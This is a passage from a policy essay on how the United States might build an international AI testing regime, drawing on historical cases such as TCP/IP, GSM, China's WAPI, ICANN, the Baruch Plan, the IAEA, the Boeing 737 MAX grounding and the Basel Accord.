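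The administration can also argue that the controls were a stopgap until it had better rules. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that they were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If Congress wrote such standards into law and the government published them, other countries could predict when Washington would use its power.

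This power has limits. It worked because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled, and an order to the publisher of an open-weight model would have come too late. Lutnick's letter barred only foreigners, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone only because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company with better identity checks could obey a similar order by cutting off foreigners alone. That would not protect anyone from American criminals, and Washington would feel less pressure to lift the order because American customers would not be complaining.

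### Ikenberry's argument for binding oneself

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a powerful state might choose to limit its own freedom. The book is about the settlements that follow major wars, when one state is suddenly much stronger than the rest. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. If they resist or keep their distance, the leader has to spend money and effort to keep them in line. It can instead offer to accept institutions that restrain it if the weaker states join an order that mostly suits it. The leader then gives up some of what it could take today in return for arrangements that may outlast its advantage.

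In Ikenberry's account, the United States restrained its own power after 1945 through bodies such as NATO and the International Monetary Fund. Members were still unequal, since the United States has always had the largest share of votes in the IMF. Ikenberry also thinks that democracies' promises are more believable, because foreigners can watch their debates, lobby their officials and see a change of policy coming. The United States gives up that advantage when it leaves a testing framework unpublished.

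Sceptics reply that institutions restrain a strong state only until it badly wants to leave. In 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on the arrangement. The objection is serious, although the IMF survived and its members still use it. An institution can give a state more to lose by leaving suddenly and make its exit more visible, which is of some help to a partner that would otherwise get no warning.

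A promise of restraint also works better if outsiders can enforce it. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The White House declassified documents and in 2014 issued a directive with safeguards for foreigners. The EU's highest court nevertheless struck down two successive arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In the second ruling, in 2020, it objected that the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in American courts.

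Congress could apply these lessons to the testing body that Hassabis proposes. The law creating the body could require it to publish its risk categories and pass marks but keep its test questions private. Governments that accepted its results could get seats and votes, with votes weighted as in the IMF if Washington insisted. The Commerce Department could keep an emergency power to cut off a model, but each cut-off would end after, say, ten days unless the body found the model had failed a test. Foreign customers could challenge a cut-off in court.

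Under such a law, Lutnick could have sent the same letter on 12 June, but by 22 June the department would have had to show its evidence to a board that included Britain, which had tested Fable 5 itself. The drawback for Washington is that it would have to share details of a dangerous weakness with foreigners and might lose the vote. Congress could later repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public. In July Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for much the same thing, saying in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that partners should be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

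Ikenberry's bargain is easiest to strike while the leading country is well ahead, because other countries then gain more from its restraint. American developers lead their Chinese rivals by months, so Washington may get worse terms if it waits.

### The cost of using access as leverage

The risk of a sudden cut-off can lead foreign customers to prepare an alternative to an American model even while they keep using it. Suppose a German bank gains €10 million a year by using the best American model instead of an open-weight model on its own computers, and a sudden cut-off would cost it €50 million. Without a backup, the American model is worth using only if the chance of a cut-off is below one in five each year. If the bank can keep the open model ready for €2 million a year, and this would prevent the whole loss, the backup is worth buying once the yearly chance of a cut-off rises above one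 in 25. The bank still gains €8 million a year from the American model, so it keeps using it but is able to switch.

Governments seem to have reasoned in a similar way. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Bhadelia has an interest in saying this because Cohere sells one of the alternatives, but the description fits the EU, which signed the Pax Silica declaration the same month it launched its sovereignty package.

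The leverage in Altman's proposal comes from access to American models. A threat to withhold them can win agreement to an American rule now, but each time Washington carries out such a threat, more partners have reason to pay for a backup. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's AI lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but reduce allies' dependence later.

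Europe's new data centres will take years to build, so the leverage will not disappear at once, and Washington still has time to decide what its partners should expect. From the cut-off in June, they learned mostly about their supplier. They would learn something about the model if Washington cut off only models that had failed a test its partners could check.

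## What earlier technical standards show about home advantage

Governments have argued before about whose technology the world should use and who should write its standards. Hosting the leading developers was not always enough for a country's standard to win, and even where an American standard won, the US government's official rules had little to do with it.

| Technology | Who led | What spread | Main reason |
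|---|---|---|---|
| Internet protocols | United States, with French and British ideas | TCP/IP, from the United States | Working software was available early |
| Second-generation mobile phones | No clear leader | GSM, from Europe | European operators agreed on one system and a start date |
| Wi-Fi security | United States | 802.11i, from a US-based institute | Wi-Fi was already in wide use, and China had kept parts of its rival secret |
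| Internet names | United States | ICANN's system, without US government oversight since 2016 | Washington gave up its role on its own conditions |

### TCP/IP and the OSI model

Computers on different networks can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols, which are rules for formatting, addressing and delivering messages. Researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, developed the internet's main protocols, TCP/IP. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a rival project at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a plan to divide networking into seven layers, from cables up to applications such as email, and to write international standards for each.

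The United States led in building networks, but not all the ideas were American. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces part of TCP/IP's design to the French researcher Louis Pouzin. In 1975 Pouzin and the American Vint Cerf submitted a protocol to the international committee for telephone standards, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf then went to work at ARPA, where developers did not need such a committee's approval.

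European governments backed OSI through their purchasing. The *Council Decision of 22 December 1986 on standardization* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to make public bodies refer to European or international standards when buying information technology, partly to encourage the use of OSI. It allowed exceptions, including for innovative projects and for contracts below 100,000 ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

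The US government backed OSI too, even though it had paid for the competing technology, TCP. In February 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside TCP and eventually to use OSI alone, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*. From 15 August 1990 all federal agencies had to specify OSI protocols when they bought new network products, according to *GOSIP Overview*.

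The order came too late to matter much, because people were already using TCP/IP. The Defense Department had paid universities and a contractor to write versions for popular operating systems such as Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection. By 1987 more than 140 companies were selling or developing TCP/IP products, according to a trade newsletter.

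OSI's committees were slower. Delegates even argued about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on one of two basic designs, they included both, which made the standard larger and more complex. Russell blames the project's openness. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM, which steered the discussion to suit its own business. TCP/IP's designers had an easier task. They had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department, according to a summary of Russell's later book quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026).

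In *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) accepts most of this history but puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start. Each person who joins a network makes it more useful to the next, so an early lead tends to grow. The two explanations are compatible, because the committees' delays gave TCP/IP time to build its lead.

A federal panel concluded in 1994 that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994)). The Commerce Department dropped the OSI requirement the next year (NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995)). The European decision remained law until the end of 2012, long after its subject had become irrelevant.

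The US government helped TCP/IP become the standard mainly by paying for working software and being its first large customer. This suggests that an AI test will spread faster if laboratories in other countries can download and run it than if it exists only as a document written by a committee. Britain's AI Security Institute took this approach in 2024 when it published Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for anyone to use. The US government has instead classified its benchmarks for AI models' hacking ability.

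### GSM and the American phone networks

In the early 1980s, the United States had one standard for analogue mobile phones, approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while Europe had several. Phones often stopped working when subscribers crossed a European border. The United States and Europe swapped approaches for the next generation of phones, which was digital.

European postal and telephone authorities decided in 1982 to develop a common digital standard, which became GSM. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how the standard became a working service. European law required governments to reserve the same band of radio frequencies for it. On 7 September 1987, network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to GSM by 1 January 1991. Manufacturers could then design equipment knowing that these operators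 had promised to buy it.

GSM had more than a million users in Europe by the end of 1993. The FCC did not finish its first auction of frequencies for the new digital services until March 1995, and it let each operator choose its own technology. Four digital standards competed in the United States, including GSM and CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm promoted.

*Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) attributes Europe's influence on global mobile rules partly to the United States' late move to digital mobile service. The United States already had cheap, reliable landlines, which shows that a country can fall behind in a new technology because the old one works well. Europe's influence also depended on the agreement between its operators, since 13 incompatible digital systems would have split the market for manufacturers into small pieces.

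The common standard, GSM, greatly benefited European industry. Customers could use their phones abroad, and manufacturers could spread their costs over more handsets. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, credits this larger market with making European manufacturers world leaders. GSM also spread to Asia, Australia and the Americas and became by far the biggest system of its generation, according to ITU's *GSM Case Study*.

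The American approach also had benefits. Competition between systems pushed companies to improve them, and CDMA networks offered more and better data services than GSM. Both main third-generation standards, including the one Europe chose, used coding methods derived from CDMA. Americans on different networks could still call each other because the operators connected their systems. Gruber and Verboven found that having a single standard significantly sped up the adoption of analogue phones but not of digital ones. They suggest that the benefits of competition between digital systems cancelled out the benefits of a single standard.

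Europe then used its procedures to protect its lead. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) weighted votes by a company's sales in Europe and required 71% of the weighted vote for agreement. Qualcomm had almost no European sales, so it had very little influence, even though third-generation phones would use methods derived from its technology. In 1999 ETSI approved the WCDMA standard before any equipment for it existed. After Qualcomm appealed to regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, the European authorities agreed to permit other standards, but most European operators stayed with WCDMA.

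The rival American-backed standard, CDMA2000, led at first. It was a simple upgrade for existing CDMA networks, and by the end of January 2003 it had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, against 160,000 for WCDMA. After a slow and expensive start, WCDMA eventually became the more widely used of the two, helped by a large group of committed customers, the operators that already ran GSM.

American AI rules in 2026 are fragmented, more like the American phone market of 1995 than like GSM. Three states have their own laws, six companies have a voluntary accord with the White House, and three companies are planning their own standards authority. This variety may produce better tests. But phone companies could connect their networks, and there is no similar way to connect two safety tests. If a model passes a Californian developer's test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, a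 regulator in Seoul that uses different questions still has to run its own test.

### China's WAPI standard

China tried to use its large market to establish its own wireless security standard. In November 2003, its Ministry of Information Industry declared Wi-Fi's built-in security inadequate, a fair complaint because researchers had shown in 2001 how to break it. The ministry's solution was WAPI, a Chinese standard that took effect on 1 December 2003, with compliance compulsory from 1 June 2004, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2004).

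Foreign companies objected mainly to how they would have to comply. InformationWeek reported that China had given the underlying technology only to certain Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have needed a local partner. Intel and Broadcom, two of the main Wi-Fi chip makers, said they would not develop WAPI equipment (eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004)). If both sides had held firm, Chinese shops might have run short of laptops with wireless access.

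American officials raised the matter at trade talks in Washington in April 2004. According to USTR (2004), the US trade negotiator's office, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI using comments from foreign companies, and join international work on wireless security. Trade pressure stopped the mandate, but China could still ask other countries to adopt WAPI through ISO.

China submitted WAPI to a fast-track ISO ballot in October 2005. WAPI competed with 802.11i, a newer security standard from the IEEE, a US-based engineers' institute. To pass such a ballot, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative.

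The ballot closed in March 2006. InformationWeek, citing documents obtained by the trade newspaper EE Times, reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of 25 members, or 32%, had backed WAPI. The two may have counted different groups of voters, but WAPI fell far short of two-thirds in both counts.

Some members objected that China had developed WAPI in a fairly closed process and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms. They also worried that it was incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. A Chinese standards group accused the American side of spreading false information during the ballot (CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006)). Members reported intense lobbying, so the vote was not purely technical. But their objection to secret algorithms was reasonable, because outside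 experts find many of the flaws in security systems when they can examine how those systems work.

China declassified WAPI's encryption algorithm in January 2006, too late to help much in that ballot. It resubmitted the standard in 2009 and won a majority in a January 2010 vote, over objections from the American and British standards bodies, according to Linux Wireless. By then, other countries had no pressing reason to switch, and 802.11i remained the basis of Wi-Fi security outside China. Apple and other foreign companies later added WAPI to phones they sold in China while keeping ordinary Wi-Fi. Supporting both cost little, so foreign companies could add WAPI for the Chinese market without switching standards elsewhere.

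Washington could face the same objection to a secret AI test. It has a better reason for secrecy, because developers could train for the test if they saw it, but foreign officials would still need some way to check the questions, such as inspecting them under a confidentiality agreement.

### The Dubai treaty and the internet's naming system

The next dispute was about who should govern the internet. In December 2012, delegates from 151 countries met in Dubai to update the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 ITU treaty on cross-border communications. Eighty-nine countries signed the new version on 14 December (ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012)). Fifty-five did not, by the conference chairman's count (Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty*).

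The treaty's signatories included China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam (Fierce Wireless, *Fear and loathing at the WCIT*, 2012). The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, India and Kenya refused to sign. American officials objected that the treaty would extend to the internet and encourage censorship (DW, *New telecom rules worry US*, 2012).

The text was milder. It stated that the regulations did not address the content of communications, and its clause on unsolicited bulk messages said only that governments should "endeavour" to limit them. Opponents worried that a government could cite even this clause to justify inspecting messages, because filtering spam requires recognising it. The final text lacked the clear definitions that delegates had requested.

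Delegates also voted to recognise the "right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services". Some objected that human rights belong to people, not governments. Supporters wanted a promise that others would not cut their countries off, much as developing countries now want "locked-in access" to AI. The United States, which was most able to cut a country off, did not sign, so the clause did not bind it.

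Countries that stayed out of the new treaty lost little. They remained bound by the 1988 treaty, which also governed their dealings with the signatories, according to the ITU. This left two sets of regulations in force, while engineers went on developing internet standards in their own organisations. The United States could not get a majority to agree to the treaty it wanted, but its refusal to sign helped limit what the majority's treaty could change. A US refusal could weaken an AI standard from the UN or WAICO in the same way, unless developers had to follow that standard to sell their models.

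The United States did give up one formal power over the internet. Computers find websites with the help of a central directory called the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or Kenya's .ke. ICANN managed changes to the directory under a contract with the Commerce Department, which had to approve each one. In principle, the department could have blocked changes to another country's entry. Other governments had complained about this for years, and their complaints grew louder after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

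In March 2014 the department announced it would hand its role to the organisations and people who used and ran the internet. It said it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement, which ruled out the ITU. Companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups spent two years designing the new arrangements. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the plan, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block the transfer, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

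ICANN is still a nonprofit organisation under California law, so American courts keep some power over it. Governments from other countries advise its board but do not control it. The US handover of oversight is an example of the self-restraint that Ikenberry recommends, although it came 18 years after ICANN's founding and Washington decided who could take over.

Supporters of a US-led AI testing body could copy the sequence. Washington could start the body, prove that the tests work, and promise in law to give up control by a fixed date. Other countries might find the promise more believable if they helped design the later arrangements from the start. The hand-over would probably be harder than ICANN's, because the power to block the release of a dangerous AI model is much more valuable than the Commerce Department's power to approve directory changes, which was mostly clerical by 2016.

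### How ISO votes limit the leading country

ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, give each country one vote, so the leading country has little formal power. If 30 participating countries vote on a standard for AI tests, the proposal needs 20 of their votes, and the United States has one. If 10 other countries also vote, 11 negative votes out of the 40 are enough to block it. European countries could easily provide that many, and they often agree on a position in their regional standards bodies first.

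A country can have more influence over a standard before the vote than during it. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that specialists settle a standard's scope and basic principles first and the details later. They generally cannot reopen an earlier decision unless members reject the whole draft. The specialists seek consensus, defined as the absence of sustained opposition, and can overrule objections made without technical reasons. A company that hears about a draft late may therefore find that the specialists have already made the most important choices.

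Büthe and Mattli developed this argument in their 2011 book, *The New Global Rulers*, which drew on surveys of more than 2,000 companies. For product standards, they surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002. The managers worked in chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. About 32% replied, giving 1,385 responses.

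| Survey result | US companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
| Usually hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Know of it by the public enquiry stage, the last chance to influence it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards organisation for help | 3% | 16% |

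European companies were also more involved in ISO and IEC work than otherwise similar American ones. American companies reported more often than European ones that first drafts differed from their existing practice, although the average gap was small. Few companies on either side asked their governments to intervene, which is evidence against the idea that government power explains who wins.

Büthe and Mattli explain the difference by how each side organises standards at home. Most European countries have one national standards organisation, which passes on news from ISO and settles disagreements before its delegates speak. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, including about 300 trade associations. These organisations earn money by selling their own standards and have little reason to share information with non-member companies. When American delegates disagree with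 each other in an ISO meeting, other countries can more easily ignore them.

In international accounting standards, American interests usually did better than European ones, because the United States was well organised in finance and Europe was not, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). The United States was just as rich and powerful in the field where Europe had the advantage, which supports the argument that organisation made the difference.

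The survey is a limited guide to AI because it is more than 20 years old, did not cover software, and relied on what companies said about themselves. European countries also have many votes between them, which may explain some of their success. In the ISO ballot on Wi-Fi security, the winning standard came from a specialised institute based in the United States. American fragmentation seems to matter less when one organisation brings ISO a finished standard that people already use.

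ISO and the IEC write AI standards, including ISO 42001, in a joint committee called SC 42. The United States and China both participate. ANSI, the American member of ISO, provides the secretariat, which organises the committee's work. But the committee first met in Beijing in 2018, its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei at the time, and Chinese experts have led its working group on computational methods. Neither country controls the committee, and a delegate may work for a company from a different country than the one they represent.

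Only governments vote in the ITU, but companies can join its technical groups and propose standards. Chinese companies have actively done so, for example by proposing facial recognition standards in 2019, which helps explain the complaint in the US AI Action Plan. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Zhao Houlin of China as head of the ITU in January 2023, but the position does not give the United States an extra vote.

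International standards can gain legal force through trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization must use them where possible as the basis for technical regulations on goods. The obligation would apply more clearly to a medical scanner that contains AI than to a model supplied over the internet. Brazil or India could write an ISO standard for scanners into law, and an American manufacturer would have to meet it to sell there, whether or not its engineers had attended the meetings where it was drafted.

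### Compatibility and costly safety rules

Most people who use a communications standard benefit when others use it too. Countries may fight over which standard to choose, as Krasner argued, but once they agree, they have little reason to leave. Countries may also fail to agree if switching is too expensive. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs, which still differ because a common design would require many countries to replace every socket.

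A rule on dangerous AI models is different because one country can benefit from another's caution without being cautious itself. Suppose two countries each have a leading developer, and adopting a strict safety rule would cost either country $100 million a year in delays and lost sales. Each country that adopts the rule reduces the risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic everywhere, which is worth $70 million a year to each country. If both adopt it, each gains $140 million in safety and pays $100 million, so each is $40 million better off. If only one adopts it, it loses $30 million and the other gains $70 million at no cost. Each country therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both adopted the rule than if neither did.

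The numbers are invented, and real governments sometimes have enough reason to act alone. If the rule were worth $120 million to the country that adopted it, that country would gain even if no other country did the same. Protecting a model against theft may be such a case, because the developer loses a valuable product if the protection fails.

Common incident-reporting forms and mutual recognition of tests are more like communications standards, because they save effort for everyone who uses them. TCP/IP and GSM are therefore fairly good guides to how they might spread.

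Earlier technical standards are much poorer guides to binding limits. Abandoning the internet's protocols in 1995 would have cut a country's people off from everyone else, but a government that secretly exempts its AI developers from a safety limit could help them sell more and work faster. Other countries might not find out until a model had caused harm.

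## What happened when leading countries shared safety rules

Nuclear energy, aviation, banking and money laundering resemble AI risk more than phone networks do, because safety rules in these areas cost money to follow and one country's carelessness can hurt people in others. The United States had a strong position in all four when governments began to write common rules. Its lead was greatest in nuclear energy, but the first plan it proposed there failed completely.

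### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. An American committee had recommended that an international authority control all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose as negotiator, adopted most of this plan and added penalties. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the United Nations that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its know-how, but only once the control system was working. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules.

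Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. Each order left one side exposed. Baruch's would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

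The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948.

Technology was not the main obstacle. According to a 1972 study for the US Congress, the commission's scientific committee found no scientific reason to think control was impossible. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after a Soviet scientist warned that the country seemed to oppose any checks at all. But the same archives give little reason to think Stalin wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later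 that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

American officials also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run wartime research, thought the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A government that expects to lead for 20 years has little reason to compromise, and the study for Congress suggests that such estimates influenced American policy.

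Some American plans for AI have the same problem, because other countries would have to accept an American test now and trust Washington to share control of it later.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Dwight Eisenhower tried a different bargain in December 1953. The United States was no longer the only country with the bomb, but it had reactors and fuel that other countries wanted. It offered to share them for peaceful uses with countries that accepted safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons. By the end of 1959 it had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries, according to Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India distrusted the agency's safeguards and accepted them only when it became clear that it could not get American civilian technology otherwise.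 For the same reason, Western European governments designed their own nuclear agency's safeguards to meet American demands.

The IAEA opened in 1957 and started badly. Eisenhower had wanted it to do four main jobs, and Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that it had no early prospect of doing any of them. Its board spent week-long sessions arguing about matters such as who should represent China. Soviet delegates called safeguards a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. The first inspection rules, from 1961, gave governments at least a week's notice of a routine visit and let them choose the inspectors' airport and route.

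In 1963 the Soviet Union suddenly gave safeguards its full support. Its relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and China, which it had helped towards a bomb, had become a harsh critic. Fischer thinks Soviet worries about West Germany's nuclear programme mattered most. Moscow still distrusted Washington, but it had come to fear that other countries might build nuclear weapons.

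The same fear helped bring the Soviet Union into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. India had produced the plutonium for the device using a Canadian reactor, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) reports that India's alleged misuse of Western technology reminded Soviet officials of their own experience with China. Soviet membership was essential because a buyer refused by the United States could otherwise have gone to Moscow.

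The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 made the bargain much broader. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Almost all industrialised countries had joined by the early 1980s.

Negotiators had to weaken the inspections to get West Germany and Japan to join. Both countries worried about industrial espionage, so inspectors could normally visit only agreed points in plants that a government had declared. Iraq ran a large weapons programme under these rules, and nobody discovered it until 1991. The IAEA then began to look for undeclared activity too.

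Inspectors still need a government to let them in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not allowed them into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while it faced military threats. Fischer, writing long before this dispute, thought that the effectiveness of safeguards had largely depended on American support. Inspectors who depend on one powerful country may struggle when that country is a party to the conflict.

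### Altman's comparison with the IAEA

OpenAI has long wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its *Governance of superintelligence* describes an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits for any project above a certain threshold. Sam Altman repeated the comparison in India in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. SiliconANGLE reported that in July he named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models for his US-led forum.

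Altman would offer models to countries that follow the forum's rules, much as Eisenhower offered reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspection. The IAEA's history is also a reason to be patient if the forum starts out weak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 countries are now members.

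The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* notes, but then spent years fighting on the agency's board. This history weakens a common objection to the comparison with AI, which is that the main powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI.

A bigger problem is that the IAEA did not restrain the leading countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept any safeguards, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads while inspectors checked nuclear fuel in Japan. Altman wants his forum to be a check on the frontier labs, most of which are American. The Baruch Plan would have put the leading country's most dangerous nuclear work under international control, but it failed. American and Soviet inspectors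 did visit each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but the two countries had similar arsenals and each gained from seeing the other's.

AI is also harder to inspect. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and detect tiny traces of uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent, and that an inspector has to be about as capable as the developer to assess them. Baruch similarly wanted the international authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse.

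Inspectors could count chips instead, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks for lessons in the IAEA's methods, which include material accounting, on-site inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images. Counting chips would show how much computing power a company had, but not what it was used for. The same chips can train a model to summarise medical records or to break into a bank, whereas highly enriched uranium has far fewer harmless uses.

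### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The United States dominated the production of transport aircraft in 1944, when it invited other governments to Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. It wanted airlines to compete freely for international routes, while Britain wanted an international body to allocate them. They agreed on safety but not on routes. The Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise the airworthiness certificates that other countries issue for aircraft they register, if the certificates meet agreed minimum standards. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes those standards, until 1970.

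The organisation cannot ground an aircraft, so enforcement depends on countries that control valuable routes. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities. If an authority fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. For more than two years after the FAA downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States.

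A separate certificate covers the design of each type of aircraft. By custom, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country led in grounding a type and in letting it fly again, and other regulators usually followed. The aviation consultancy CAPA calls this a "gentlemen's agreement". The FAA was the home regulator for Boeing's aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the FAA and its Chinese counterpart also agreed in 2017 to recognise each other's airworthiness standards.

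The custom broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. A single faulty sensor could make software push the aircraft's nose down. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and a second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day. FlightGlobal wrote that people could still dismiss China's decision as politics, but the EU's regulator followed on 12 March and Canada's on 13 March. The FAA, which acted last, at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

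Li Jian, the deputy head of China's regulator, said that the FAA and Boeing had not satisfactorily answered the regulator's questions after the first crash. "They have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead," he said (Los Angeles Times, *Across the globe, a question of air safety*, 2019).

The FAA then invited other regulators into its review of the 737 MAX. China, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates agreed to send experts, according to Creedy (2019), in *Major regulators join international panel reviewing the 737 MAX*. When the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, other regulators checked its work rather than simply accepting its decision, according to Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX*. European and Canadian regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Europe added its own requirements. China did not approve it until December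 2021, according to PlaneFYI's *Boeing 737 MAX*.

A year after the crash in Ethiopia, Dai Whittingham of Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society said that "the straightforward acceptance of another regulator's work, has been shaken" (Claims Journal, 2020). But countries did not abandon the common rules. The system worked better than the FAA did, because other regulators could still ground an aircraft and had engineers to review it. A government that accepts an American AI test would be wise to keep the power to block an AI system and the engineers to review it.

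The 737 MAX also shows the risk of letting companies check themselves. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing knew the aircraft best, just as AI developers know their systems best, which is why Hassabis wants them to help design the first tests. But Boeing had a strong commercial reason to finish quickly, as AI developers do.

Foreign regulators lost confidence in the FAA because it was slow to act on a danger they could all see. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted overnight on a danger it did not describe. In both cases, other governments could not see good reasons for the decision.

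AI failures may be harder to recognise than air crashes. When two new aircraft of the same type crashed within five months, every regulator knew about it. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never find out which AI model the hackers used, so governments might go on trusting a bad AI test for years.

### The Basel Accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money. If a bank has $8 million of capital and has lent $100 million, it can lose $8 million before its depositors and other lenders are at risk. Capital is expensive because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. A bank with only $3 million of capital can offer cheaper loans, but it is more likely to fail, and its failure can damage banks abroad.

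The central banks of ten large economies founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks unpaid. The 2008 financial crisis led to the third version of the committee's capital rules, Basel III. The Brookings article on AI standards wrongly dates the committee itself to after that crisis.

The first Basel Accord began with a debt crisis. Several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in the early 1980s, and Congress pressed regulators to make American banks hold more capital. The banks complained that this would help their Japanese competitors, which had less capital and had won more than a third of international lending. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital rule. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it too to do business in New York or London.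 Other governments then negotiated. The resulting accord of July 1988 required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk.

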